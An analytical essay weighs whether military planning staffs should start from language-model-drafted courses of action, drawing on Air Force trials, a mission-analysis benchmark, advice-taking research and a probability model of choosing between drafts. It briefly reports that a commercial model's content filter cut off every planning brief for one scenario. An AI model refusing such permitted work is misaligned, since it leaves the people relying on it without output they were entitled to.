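# Should military staffs resist anchoring on language-model plans that are better than their own?

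## What does it mean for a staff to anchor on a model's plan, and when is that a mistake?

A military staff is the group of officers who analyse a mission for a commander, develop and compare ways of carrying it out, and recommend one. Each candidate plan, called a course of action, states who does what, where, when and for what purpose. Language models can now write courses of action too, and officers who have tried them often advise others to write their own first and look at the model's afterwards, so that its plan does not constrain their thinking. This advice rests on the assumption that the staff's own plan is worth protecting.

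Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie's *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how their own brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used an AI tool to draft an order during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at the map and talked through a complex defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers interrupted to add detail. Thirty minutes later, the tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order.

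That tool wrote up a plan whose concept the plans officer had already built by hand with the commander and the operations officer. Nobody asked the AI for a course of action. Suppose instead that at hour twelve the whiteboard is still half empty, and the software produces a complete course of action for the tired staff, with phases, timings and a main effort. It reads better than anything the staff has so far. A course of action first written by a language model or other planning software is a model draft. Should the officers start from it, or put it aside until they have written an independent draft, meaning one they write before seeing any model draft?

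### From mission to order

Staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information a decision needs (Richards and Arrington, *The Machine Staff*, 2026). Officers for intelligence, operations, logistics and other areas each hold part of it. The commander frames the problem, sets the end state and accepts the risk. The staff keeps the estimates up to date, compares the options and turns the commander's guidance into orders.

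The US Army's planning procedure, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, wargames each one against a likely enemy response, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one, and writes the order. Developing a course of action is the inventive part. A planning guide from the Marine Corps Association breaks it into smaller jobs: arraying the friendly and enemy forces, giving each subordinate unit a purpose and then its tasks, sequencing the actions, and dividing the operation into phases.

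The courses of action that the staff drafts at this third step limit all the later steps. The wargame tests only those courses of action, and if they all come from one draft, the staff is comparing variants of a single idea. Time is also short, because Army practice reserves two-thirds of the available planning time for subordinate units. The Fort Polk brigade spent roughly twenty-three hours on each of its three orders. An hour spent on a second draft leaves an hour less for the wargame or for the battalions' own planning.

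### How far the models had got by late 2026

By autumn 2026, the Pentagon had given nearly all its personnel access to language models. Its GenAI.mil platform began with a military version of Google's Gemini, and reporters at DefenseScoop found the rollout hasty, according to Fortune (2026). More than 1.3 million personnel used the platform within five months, according to department figures in CDO Magazine. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil followed in August 2026 for unclassified work, including planning and logistics.

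Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026, is closer to operations. Its human-supervised AI agents are meant to support operational planning, among other work, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, while commanders still make every decision. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that planners had also used AI for the American operations in Venezuela and Iran, but it uses "AI" to cover targeting and data systems such as Maven as well as language models.

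Staffs that have access to language models do not necessarily use them. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, found Pentagon staff officers doing essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that when the Marine Corps's staff college gave some students a language model for four planning exercises, they used it mostly for mission analysis and much less in the later steps. The Army's staff college has also tried AI agents on mission analysis. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that two students with agents finished in two hours a job that took a staff of fourteen about five, although the agents could not draw the maps. Officers have been slowest to use the software for course-of-action development.

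It is easy to see why a staff would adopt model-first drafting, in which it starts from a model's draft and checks or revises it. Experts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a person needs far less time to check a draft than to write one. Barry and Wilcox of the Army War College, also writing for the Modern War Institute, report a division operations officer's remark that in a crisis, with too few people or too little experience, it is often easier "to edit than create". But checking still takes real work. At Fort Polk the section chiefs caught invented control measures and travel times that were wrong by thirty to sixty minutes, all in well-written prose.

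Under the opposite rule, staff-first drafting, the staff commits to its own draft before seeing the model's. The best-known military support for this rule comes from a July 2025 game at the Army War College, which Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) watched and describe in *AI Command and Staff*. A team with access to GPT-4o asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players didn't notice until thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that people should think about a problem before they ask a model about it.

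The story is weak evidence, and its tellers call it anecdotal. It concerns one team and a model that was old by the end of 2026. Nobody knows what plan the same team would have written without the model, or whether that plan would have respected the limits any better. Wilcox and Metcalf call what happened to the team anchoring, and much of their argument depends on that description.

### Anchors that mean nothing and anchors that mean something

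The term "anchoring" comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, then asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap. The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so any influence it had on the estimates was an error.

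Another of their experiments gets less attention but matters more to a staff. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the right answer is 40,320. The students made their own anchors from the first few multiplications, rather than being given one, and did not move far enough from them.

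A staff that drafts its own plan first will still anchor, but on its own draft instead of the model's. That draft has a known bias toward optimism. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a plan succeeds only if every step in a series succeeds, and that people anchor on the odds of a single step, so they overestimate the odds of the whole plan. Seven steps that each work nine times in ten will all work less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), yet most subjects in one experiment preferred betting on a chain like that to betting on an even chance.

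Below, anchoring means the pull of a first-seen answer on a later judgement, whether or not the pull improves that judgement. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a model's draft carries information about the problem, and a staff that ignored the draft completely would lose that information.

Psychologists who study advice have a measure of how much of it people use. A person gives a first answer, sees the adviser's, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice, in the form that Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give, is

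$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who keeps their own estimate and 1 for someone who fully adopts the adviser's. Suppose a staff thinks a river crossing will take 10 hours, the model estimates 16, and the staff settles on 12. The weight of advice is (12 − 10)/(16 − 10), or about 0.33. If the crossing really takes 15 hours, the staff has cut its error from 5 hours to 3, but adopting the model's estimate would have cut it to 1.

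The average weight is usually lower than that, between 0.2 and 0.3 according to Himmelstein and Budescu. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, likewise found that people give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. These findings come mostly from people estimating quantities with other people's advice, so they apply only loosely to staffs using software. A course of action also isn't a number, and the midpoint between an attack in the north and an attack in the south is usually not a plan. The measure also requires a first answer from the staff, so when the model drafts first, nobody can tell how far it moved them.

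### Is following good advice a bias?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, applied the idea of anchoring to AI advice. They asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about the student and the prediction of a simple statistical model. They first worked through fifteen practice cases with the answers supplied. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. On the test cases, the model was about two-thirds accurate before the researchers reversed eight of its 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%.

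In the first experiment, 47 people had between 10 and 25 seconds for each case. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a sign that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and that people adjust more when they have more time.

The second experiment, with 479 people, gave participants three useful facts that the model lacked. People working alone were right 61.9% of the time, the model 60%, and the four groups of people who saw its predictions between 61% and 61.9%. Those flat totals hide two effects that cancelled out. When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction did worse than people who had not. When it was right, they did better. Rastogi and colleagues call the harm anchoring bias, while granting that anchoring helps whenever the AI is correct. (Every group that got advice saw it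 before deciding, so the study has nothing to tell a staff about whether to draft first.)

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to the label “anchoring bias”. The experimenters had told the participants that the model was right 85% of the time, and the participants had seen this in practice. Collins argues that they treated its prediction as a prior, a reasonable starting belief, and that acting on credible information is not a bias even when the information turns out to be false.

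The formal model that Rastogi and colleagues set out bears Collins out. In it a person weighs two answers by multiplying three ratios:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{own evidence})^{\alpha} \times (\text{AI prediction})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior belief})^{\gamma}$$

A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring bias means that β is greater than 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than it should. Suppose your own evidence and prior belief together favour a pass by 3 to 1, and the model predicts a fail. If you believe the model is right 85% of the time, its prediction favours a fail by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. The combined odds then favour a fail by nearly 2 to 1, so you should switch even with β equal to 1. If you had known that the true figure was 58%, the prediction would have favoured a fail by only about 1.4 to 1, and you should have stuck with a pass. The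 experiments measured how often people agreed with the AI, and agreement alone cannot distinguish a person who overweights the advice from one who believed a false claim about its accuracy.

Collins suspects that if the model really had been 85% accurate, people would have anchored on it too little, because in most prediction tasks of this kind the model beats the unaided person, and people who are allowed to adjust its answers tend to adjust them too much. Canter counts both over-reliance (following advice that is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting advice that is right) among the risks of automating staff work.

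Collins seems to be right about the word. But a staff can still go wrong as those participants did, by reasoning soundly from an inflated figure. Rastogi and colleagues defend their 85% as realistic because models are often used on cases unlike the ones they learned from, and planning against a new enemy on new terrain is such a case. The participants at least had fifteen practice cases with the answers supplied, whereas a staff almost never learns how the plan it rejected would have turned out. Anchoring on a model's draft is therefore a mistake when the draft influences the staff more than its quality warrants, and the cause may be that the staff overestimates the model rather than that it is biased.

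### The argument to test

If model drafts really are better, the case against staff-first drafting is short:

1. On average, the model draft is a better plan than the independent draft that the same staff would write in the time it has.
2. Anchoring on the model draft moves the final plan towards it.
3. Staff-first drafting moves the final plan away from it, because people who already have an answer give advice too little weight.
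4. So a staff that resists the pull ends up, on average, with a worse plan.

An Air Force trial gives some support to the claim that model drafts are better. Richards and Arrington report that software's courses of action scored 97% for viability (whether a plan could be carried out within limits such as fuel and forces), compared with 48% for human planners. The claim about staff-first drafting has weaker support because it relies on studies of numerical estimates. Experiments that vary the order of drafting are better evidence.

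The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that officers don't depart from the model's draft mainly where it is wrong. A staff that kept the sound parts and rewrote only the bad ones would gain by resisting. Rastogi and colleagues found slight evidence of this skill. One group got extra time on cases where the model was unsure, and a label told them it was unsure. When the model was wrong on those cases, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for the other groups with advice. Over all the cases, though, the group did not do significantly better.

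Four objections remain even if the argument holds for one staff and one plan. Headquarters that all start from the same model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas weaker but differing plans would have failed in different places. An enemy who has that model, or one like it, may be able to guess the plan. Officers who stop drafting may lose the ability to tell a good draft from a bad one, which they need when the model drafts first. And somebody has to answer for the plan, which is hard when nobody on the staff made the choices in it.

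## Are model-drafted plans really better than a staff's own?

The argument for starting from a model's draft fails if that draft is no better than the staff's own. A proper test would give a staff and a model the same problem, with the time each would have in the field. Judges who don't know where each plan came from would then score how it fares against an enemy who fights back. No trial so far has done all of this. The Air Force's 2025 trial in Las Vegas came closest.

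### The Air Force trials

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of short experiments in which software teams build planning tools in about two weeks and military crews try them out. In the second experiment, DASH 2, the tools only had to pick the best available weapon for an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's official account, that the software answered in less than ten seconds, produced about thirty times as many options as crews working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

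That is about 300 solutions per problem, and somebody has to choose among them. Henley mentions one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid and a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 options would be invalid.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was blunter with reporters. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that crews wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes while the tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the machine's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. This can be consistent with the official line, because software that is "on par" with people makes mistakes about as often as they do, and the crews presumably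 made some too. But it means DASH 2 showed a large gain in speed and none in quality, and the argument for model-first drafting depends on a gain in quality.

The gain in quality appeared in DASH 3, in the autumn of 2025. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain used tools from six companies and one Air Force team. This time the task was to plan a whole course of action, including the supporting aircraft, jamming and refuelling that a main attack needs. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results that Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, announced in January 2026. The tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable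 and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

The gap of 49 percentage points is very large, but several features of the trial make it hard to know how much of it would remain in a fairer comparison.

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the human planners as a group. Henley gives no scores for the other tools. A staff in the field can't choose its software after seeing the scores, so it needs to know how well an ordinary tool does, or how well the best tool does on new problems.

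The best tool also had help from its developers. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund told reporters that they had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents into a form the algorithm could use. The crews received the same briefing, about 20 pages ranging from the commander's intent to tables of missile statistics, but had to keep it in their heads and often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. Ohlund noted that the computer does not forget, which is a real advantage, but the developers did their preparation before the clock started, and a headquarters in a crisis would have to find somebody to do it.

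Ohlund's team deliberately took the people who scored 48% outside their normal training, gave them an hour for problems that cut across air, sea, space and cyberspace, and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks they were used to. So the 48% doesn't measure how well an experienced staff would do on familiar problems with its usual networks. Whether that counts against the trial depends on the kind of war one expects, since the first week of a real war would probably bring plenty of unfamiliar problems too.

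Weather caused errors in some of the software tested in DASH 2, a few weeks before DASH 3. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand, announcing an airfield closure or a delay as part of the scenario. The tools that did so well in DASH 3 may therefore never have faced the kind of problem that caused those errors.

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the 97% tool as a language model. The organisers were clearly considering language models, since Ohlund said that the team saw no hallucinations (confident output that is false or irrelevant) and warned that language models untrained in military jargon might still produce them. But the winning software could equally have been a conventional program that searches through routes and fuel states, or a mixture of the two. The difference matters a good deal to a staff that opens a general-purpose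 chatbot and expects the same quality, though it may not matter to the commander who gets the plan.

The crews were moderately impressed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. He added that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan.

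The follow-up trials of 2026 have not settled whether model-drafted plans are better than a staff's own. In June, Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* described an experiment in which developers connected the tools from the first three sprints. Captain Adam Sochia reported that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six. The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the event reported a remarkable rise in the volume and quality of the plans during the second week, but gave no number. Another sprint followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* focuses on workload and on connecting rival companies' software, and it also gives no viability score for people or machines. The Air Force has still not published a repeat of the comparison of 97% with 48%, which is more than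 a year old.

On balance, DASH 3 supports the claim that good software with clean data wrote more workable plans than hurried people who did not know the subject well, which is narrower than the headline. The gap was so wide that it would probably shrink under fairer conditions but not disappear, though this is a guess.

### What language models do with staff work

The most recent evidence on language models concerns mission analysis, the step before anyone proposes a course of action. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on ten invented crises. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which also makes Donovan, the software from the Army War College game. For each crisis, a model received the packet a staff would get, with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or in conflict with one another, and had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words.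 Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that planning experts had drawn up across the ten crises. It agreed with four qualified planners about as well as the planners agreed with each other.

The best model got 62% of the items right. The models passed 58% of the items when a single document stated the answer outright, 49% when they had to combine several documents, and 33% when they had to infer a judgement that no document contained. They were good at listing constraints (72%) but poor at working out which decisions the commander would face later (38%) and what information those decisions would require (31%).

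About six failures in ten were omissions. In one scenario, the mission was to protect civilians in Cuba. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weak points in one section and recommended publishing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Nothing in the brief was false, so an officer checking it for errors would have found none on that point. A typical brief also contained three to five outright mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

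Nobody knows whether 62% is worse than a staff would do, because no humans wrote briefs for the test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a human brief takes a planning team a week or more. The planners who helped check the grading agreed with one another only moderately, so even a careful human brief would probably lose marks under somebody else's list. The word limit also lowered the models' scores, which rose when the researchers removed it. A score of 62% is therefore not necessarily a failing grade, and a team at hour twelve might not reach it.

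The content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief the model wrote for one of the ten crises and four of five for another, a result unrelated to planning skill. A headquarters that relies on a commercial model could be left without a draft.

Before the July 2025 game in which a flawed plan misled a team, the Army War College tested language models with staff officers from US Army Northern Command and found more basic faults. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the models could not reliably do arithmetic, truly reason about space, or dependably remember anything beyond the text they can take in at once. They do not name the model tested, and they grant that the technology has since advanced.

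Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which student strategists worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students forgot about it, and Donovan's output did not mention it either. They conclude that language models, by design, cannot reason their way to anything without precedent in their data. That conclusion is too strong, because newer models got a third of the inferred judgements in MA-Bench right. The Taiwan example does fit the pattern of omissions, but it is a poor argument for preferring the students' own draft, which also left Taiwan out.

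Evidence on language models writing courses of action themselves is thinner. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's AIP platform to draft courses of action for a battalion and tested it on scenarios that senior military professionals had written. It showed promise on specific scenarios, but it also misread data and gave inconsistent answers. It was weakest at graphics, which is a serious gap because military staffs plan on maps.

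Staffs that have used the tools in exercises have mostly not measured how good the plans were. The software at the Marine Corps's staff college did not depend on any particular language model, so the results can't be tied to one. Chapa and Cantu did notice that an Army artillery officer was much keener to consult the tool when the exercise put him in a logistics or information post than when he was planning artillery. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and tended to find the tool's answers redundant. These are impressions from surveys, and experts can be wrong about how much they need help. Still, the impressions agree with DASH 3, where the software's lead appeared among people working outside their field.

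The 101st Airborne brigade's rotation at Fort Polk, often cited as a success for AI planning, is even weaker evidence about whose plan is better. The officers built their courses of action by hand, which they regard as the correct division of labour, so there was no model draft to compare with theirs. In the Modern War Institute article, Lajeunesse and colleagues, who do not name the models, say that 23 hours per order is faster than most brigades manage. They sent a usable warning order to the battalions within an hour of receiving their own orders. They also had the software generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort broke through thirty minutes early. But the tools made mistakes on clerical work, where the right answer was usually available to copy. Besides the invented control measures and wrong travel times, these mistakes included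 incorrect unit names and phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate their advance) in the wrong order.

### How much worse is a tired staff?

The argument for model drafts often depends on the staff being exhausted. The crews in DASH 3 worked under pressure but were not deprived of sleep, so the evidence on fatigue has to come from sleep research, almost none of which involves writing plans.

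*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen found that lack of sleep made decisions worse, and six found no significant effect. The studies were too varied to calculate an average effect, and most used laboratory games in which people gamble or pump up a virtual balloon until it bursts. Two findings are closer to staff work. In two studies, several nights of short sleep, which a week-long operation will produce, did more damage than a single night with none. In one of these, the damage was to people's ability to combine several sources of information. On long shifts, the review cites evidence that hospital doctors in training make riskier and more mistaken decisions when they are short of sleep, but it gives no effect size.

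Where researchers do give a size, they usually state it as a standardised difference:

$$g = \frac{\text{average score when rested} - \text{average score when short of sleep}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The two meta-analyses in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* found that losing sleep before learning something impaired memory more (g = 0.62) than losing it afterwards (g = 0.28). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.62 means that about 73% of rested learners remember more than the average sleepless one. This suggests that the worst time for a staff to be tired is when the order arrives and everyone has to absorb it. The DASH 3 crews had trouble retaining 20 pages even though the Air Force reported no sleep loss among them.

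Suppose a rested staff writes viable plans 80% of the time, and exhaustion lowers the quality of its plans by as much as it lowers memory, 0.62 standard deviations. The share of viable plans would then fall to about 59%, a serious loss but less than half the size of the gap in DASH 3. Both inputs are assumptions, so this rough calculation shows only that ordinary fatigue would not obviously make a good staff so bad that any software could beat it.

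Sleep loss does not hurt all abilities equally. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* compared several abilities in the same people and found larger effects on alertness and sustained attention than on working memory and executive function, which people use to hold and manipulate information. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* also found the largest effect on simple attention. Checking a long, fluent order for one misplaced phase line requires sustained attention, while inventing a scheme of manoeuvre probably depends more on the abilities that hold up better. If so, a tired staff writes a somewhat worse plan than usual but becomes much worse at proofreading, which is its main task when a model writes the first draft. No study has tested this on staffs, but it is a reason not to treat fatigue as a simple argument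 for model-first drafting.

Staffs can also reduce the effects of sleep loss without a language model. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of studies on military personnel, found that caffeine improved complex thinking under sleep loss by 0.54 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.93). The tests covered logical reasoning, learning and memory, and complex reactions, so this gain can't simply be set against the 0.62 above. Still, a headquarters whose plans suffer because its staff are exhausted could try coffee and a sleep rota before having a model write the first draft.

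### A plan that works and a plan that wins

The most important limit of the DASH figures is that they measure only viability, and Army planners require more than that. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the planners' criteria in its instructions to a language model: a course of action must be feasible within the available time, space and resources; acceptable, so that the advantage gained justifies the cost and risk; and suitable, so that it would accomplish the mission. Viability in DASH, as Richards and Arrington describe it, mostly means feasibility.

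If a brigade has to reach a town by dawn and only one road can carry its fuel trucks, a plan that sends everything down that road is viable, but it is also the plan that the enemy's artillery officers would prepare for. A plan that sends half the force over the hills might run short of fuel and fail the viability test, yet do better in the fight if somebody arranged a resupply. You can score a plan's viability from what you know about your own side, but you can't score its chance of winning without knowing what the enemy will do.

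Suppose that a plan that is not viable always fails. If p is the chance that a viable plan from the software beats the enemy, and q is the same chance for a viable plan from the staff, then the software's plans win 0.97 × p of the time and the staff's win 0.48 × q of the time. The staff comes out ahead only if q is more than about twice p, which is impossible if the software's viable plans win at least half the time. So the viability figures matter, and anyone who dismisses them has to believe that the staff's viable plans are much better at beating an enemy than the software's.

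But the supposition is too harsh on the staff. A staff's own wargame can expose such faults, and officers can often fix a fuel shortage once they know about it. In DASH 3, 52% of the human plans failed. Many of those might have become viable after another hour's work, but nobody measured how many.

A wargame at the Army's staff college in November 2025 shows the difference between the two tests. Two groups of student officers wrote their own courses of action over three days, then used an AI agent built on the Army's Vantage data platform as the umpire. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without the agent managed one or two. On the sixth turn, the agent found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students' logistics planners had missed. But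 the officers had to step in repeatedly. For example, the agent underestimated how many missiles a capable opponent would fire at once, so they raised the enemy's lethality by hand. This was only one exercise, and its organisers and participants wrote the account, but the results are what one would expect if software is stronger on viability than on fighting.

Few researchers have scored machine-written plans by the outcome of a battle. Goecks and Waytowich did so early, using a version of GPT-4 and a battle map in the computer game StarCraft II. A task force had to cross a river, destroy the defenders and seize an objective. It earned ten points for each unit that crossed and each enemy it destroyed, and lost ten for each unit that retreated or died. The best version of the system averaged 3.4% fewer points than a human expert, and the model's plans led to more friendly casualties.

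The comparison was unfair to both the human and the model. The human could steer every unit throughout the battle, while the model issued one set of orders at the start and could not change them. But the game's built-in software controlled the enemy, which held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, so the plans never faced an opponent who adapted. The result is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

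Later systems are better. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner in which several language-model agents divide the work. In simulation, it raised mission success by 19.4% and cut the average cost of the operation by 41.7%, compared with a language model that wrote the plan in one step. These are measures of success, so they are more relevant than viability. But the baseline was other software, so the result shows that machine plans are improving, though not how they compare with a staff's.

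The Air Force seems to have noticed the same gap. Ohlund said after the July 2026 sprint that the experiments had turned to game theory and to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where crews must weigh one risk against another. If the Air Force publishes human and machine scores on such problems, those scores will be better evidence for this question than another viability figure.

### Which staffs should accept the premise

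A staff has good reason to think the model's draft is better than its own when the problem consists mainly of constraints, such as finding tankers for a bomber raid or new bases for stranded aircraft, and the staff has planning software already loaded with clean data. The case is strongest when the officers are short of time and working outside their own field. Under those conditions, the only existing direct comparison favors the model's draft as the starting point.

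The premise is much weaker for a general-purpose language model that has just received a stack of contradictory documents. Its draft will probably cover what the documents state but omit much of what they imply, and it may get distances and terrain wrong. Specialists planning in their own field also have less to gain from it. A staff in this position therefore cannot use the 97% from Las Vegas to justify starting with the model. Whether the staff's own drafts would be better is still unproven, because the researchers who found these faults did not give people the same work.

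The case that started the argument is still untested: a competent but tired staff, a familiar kind of operation, a current language model, and an enemy who reacts. Testing it would not be expensive, because the Army's staff college already has groups with and without AI working on exercises side by side. The college would have to collect a model draft and an independent draft for each problem, keep some groups up late, and find graders and an opposing team who don't know who wrote which plan.

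## If the model's draft is better on average, what does it cost to pull away from it?

Suppose the model's draft works more often than the staff's, as seems to be true for heavily constrained problems with clean data. A cautious commander might still ask for both drafts so the staff can compare them and keep the better one. Whether the staff's independent draft helps depends mostly on how well the staff compares the two. When the model is a much better planner, the staff has to be extraordinarily good at comparing drafts for its own to help.

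### Choosing between two drafts

Let *a* be the probability that the model's draft is viable and *b* the probability that the staff's is. Assume for now that the drafts fail independently, so that a fault in one is no clue to a fault in the other. If both are viable, the reviewer can't go wrong, and if neither is, the reviewer can't go right. The choice matters only when exactly one draft is viable. Let *c* be the share of those cases in which the reviewer picks the viable one. The chance of ending up with a viable plan is then

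$$ab + c\,[\,a(1-b) + b(1-a)\,]$$

Take the figures from the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, 97% for the best tool and 48% for hurried crews outside their field, purely as an illustration. In 10,000 problems, both drafts would be viable in 4,656, only the model's in 5,044, only the staff's in 144, and neither in 156. A staff that always took the model's draft would have 9,700 viable plans. The independent draft can add at most the 144 cases in which it alone works, so even a perfect reviewer reaches only 98.4%. To collect those 144, the reviewer has to overrule the model, and each mistaken overruling throws away one of the 5,044. The independent draft therefore helps only if

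$$c > \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)}$$

which here is about 97.2%. That is also the score of a reviewer who never reads the staff's draft and picks the model's every time.

The model's advantage may be much smaller when specialists plan in their own field and the model is a general-purpose one. If the model's draft is viable 70% of the time and the staff's 60%, independently of each other, choosing between the two beats always using the model's draft as long as *c*, the chance of picking the viable draft when only one is viable, exceeds about 61%. A staff that always picked correctly would have a viable plan 88% of the time.

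| Reviewer picks the viable draft | Model 97%, staff 48% | Model 70%, staff 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Three times in four | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| Nine times in ten | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Always | 98.4% | 88.0% |
| (Model's draft, no comparison) | 97.0% | 70.0% |

Even a reviewer who is right nine times in ten leaves the staff nearly four percentage points worse off in the lopsided case, though the same reviewer leaves it more than thirteen points better off in the close case. Always getting a second plan and never getting one are therefore both bad rules, and a headquarters that doesn't know roughly how good its software is can't tell which is worse.

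Choosing between the two drafts can succeed at most *a* + *b*(1 − *a*) of the time, which is the chance that at least one works if they fail independently. Hard problems probably defeat both drafts, which lowers this ceiling. Showing the staff the model's draft first also lowers it. Suppose the model's draft works 70% of the time (*a*) and the staff's works 60% (*b*), so the ceiling is 88%. If the staff's draft simply follows the model's half the time, and is otherwise as independent as before, the ceiling falls to 79%. If it always follows the model's, the ceiling is 70% and comparing the drafts gains nothing. Anchoring improves the staff's draft, from 60% viable to 65% and then 70%, because it borrows from a better one, but it also makes that draft less useful as a second opinion. This is the best statistical argument for having the staff write its draft before anyone sees the model's,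 if it is going to write one at all.

The formula also leaves out the staff hours that an independent draft takes. Staff could spend those hours checking the model's draft instead. If a check repaired half of the model's failures and broke nothing, viability in the lopsided case would rise from 97% to 98.5%, slightly more than even a perfect choice between two drafts could achieve. In the close case, the same check would give 85%, which is better than the result from a reviewer who picks correctly nine times in ten. Half may be too generous, since nobody has measured what share of faults a staff repairs, and tired officers are likely to miss some. Still, a second draft should be judged against a careful check of the first.

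### How well do people pick?

Most of the evidence on *c* comes from medicine. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a condition equivalent to the one above. If the AI is more accurate than the people using it, and they never depart from an answer they share with the AI, the pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where people overrule it.

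They then looked at seven studies in which doctors diagnosed a case, saw an AI's answer and gave a final diagnosis. In four studies the AI, a simulated one, was more accurate than the doctors. The published counts are enough to calculate *c* for each. Where doctor and AI disagreed, the doctors settled on the right answer in 49% to 56% of cases, not much better than a coin toss. To match the AI alone, they would have needed between 56% and 68%. Seeing the AI's answer did improve the doctors' accuracy in all four studies. In one, it rose from 59% to 66%, but the AI alone scored 70%.

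By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, the doctors in those four studies fell short of the AI mainly by pulling away from it when they should have followed. When the AI was right and the doctor wrong, the doctor kept the wrong answer about 66% of the time. When the doctor was right and the AI wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer about 14% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the shortfall a "dominance trap" and suggest instead that a strong AI wears down people's readiness to correct it. All the doctors had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, as a staff would under staff-first drafting. The studies tested no other order, so they can't show whether committing first made the doctors stubborn.

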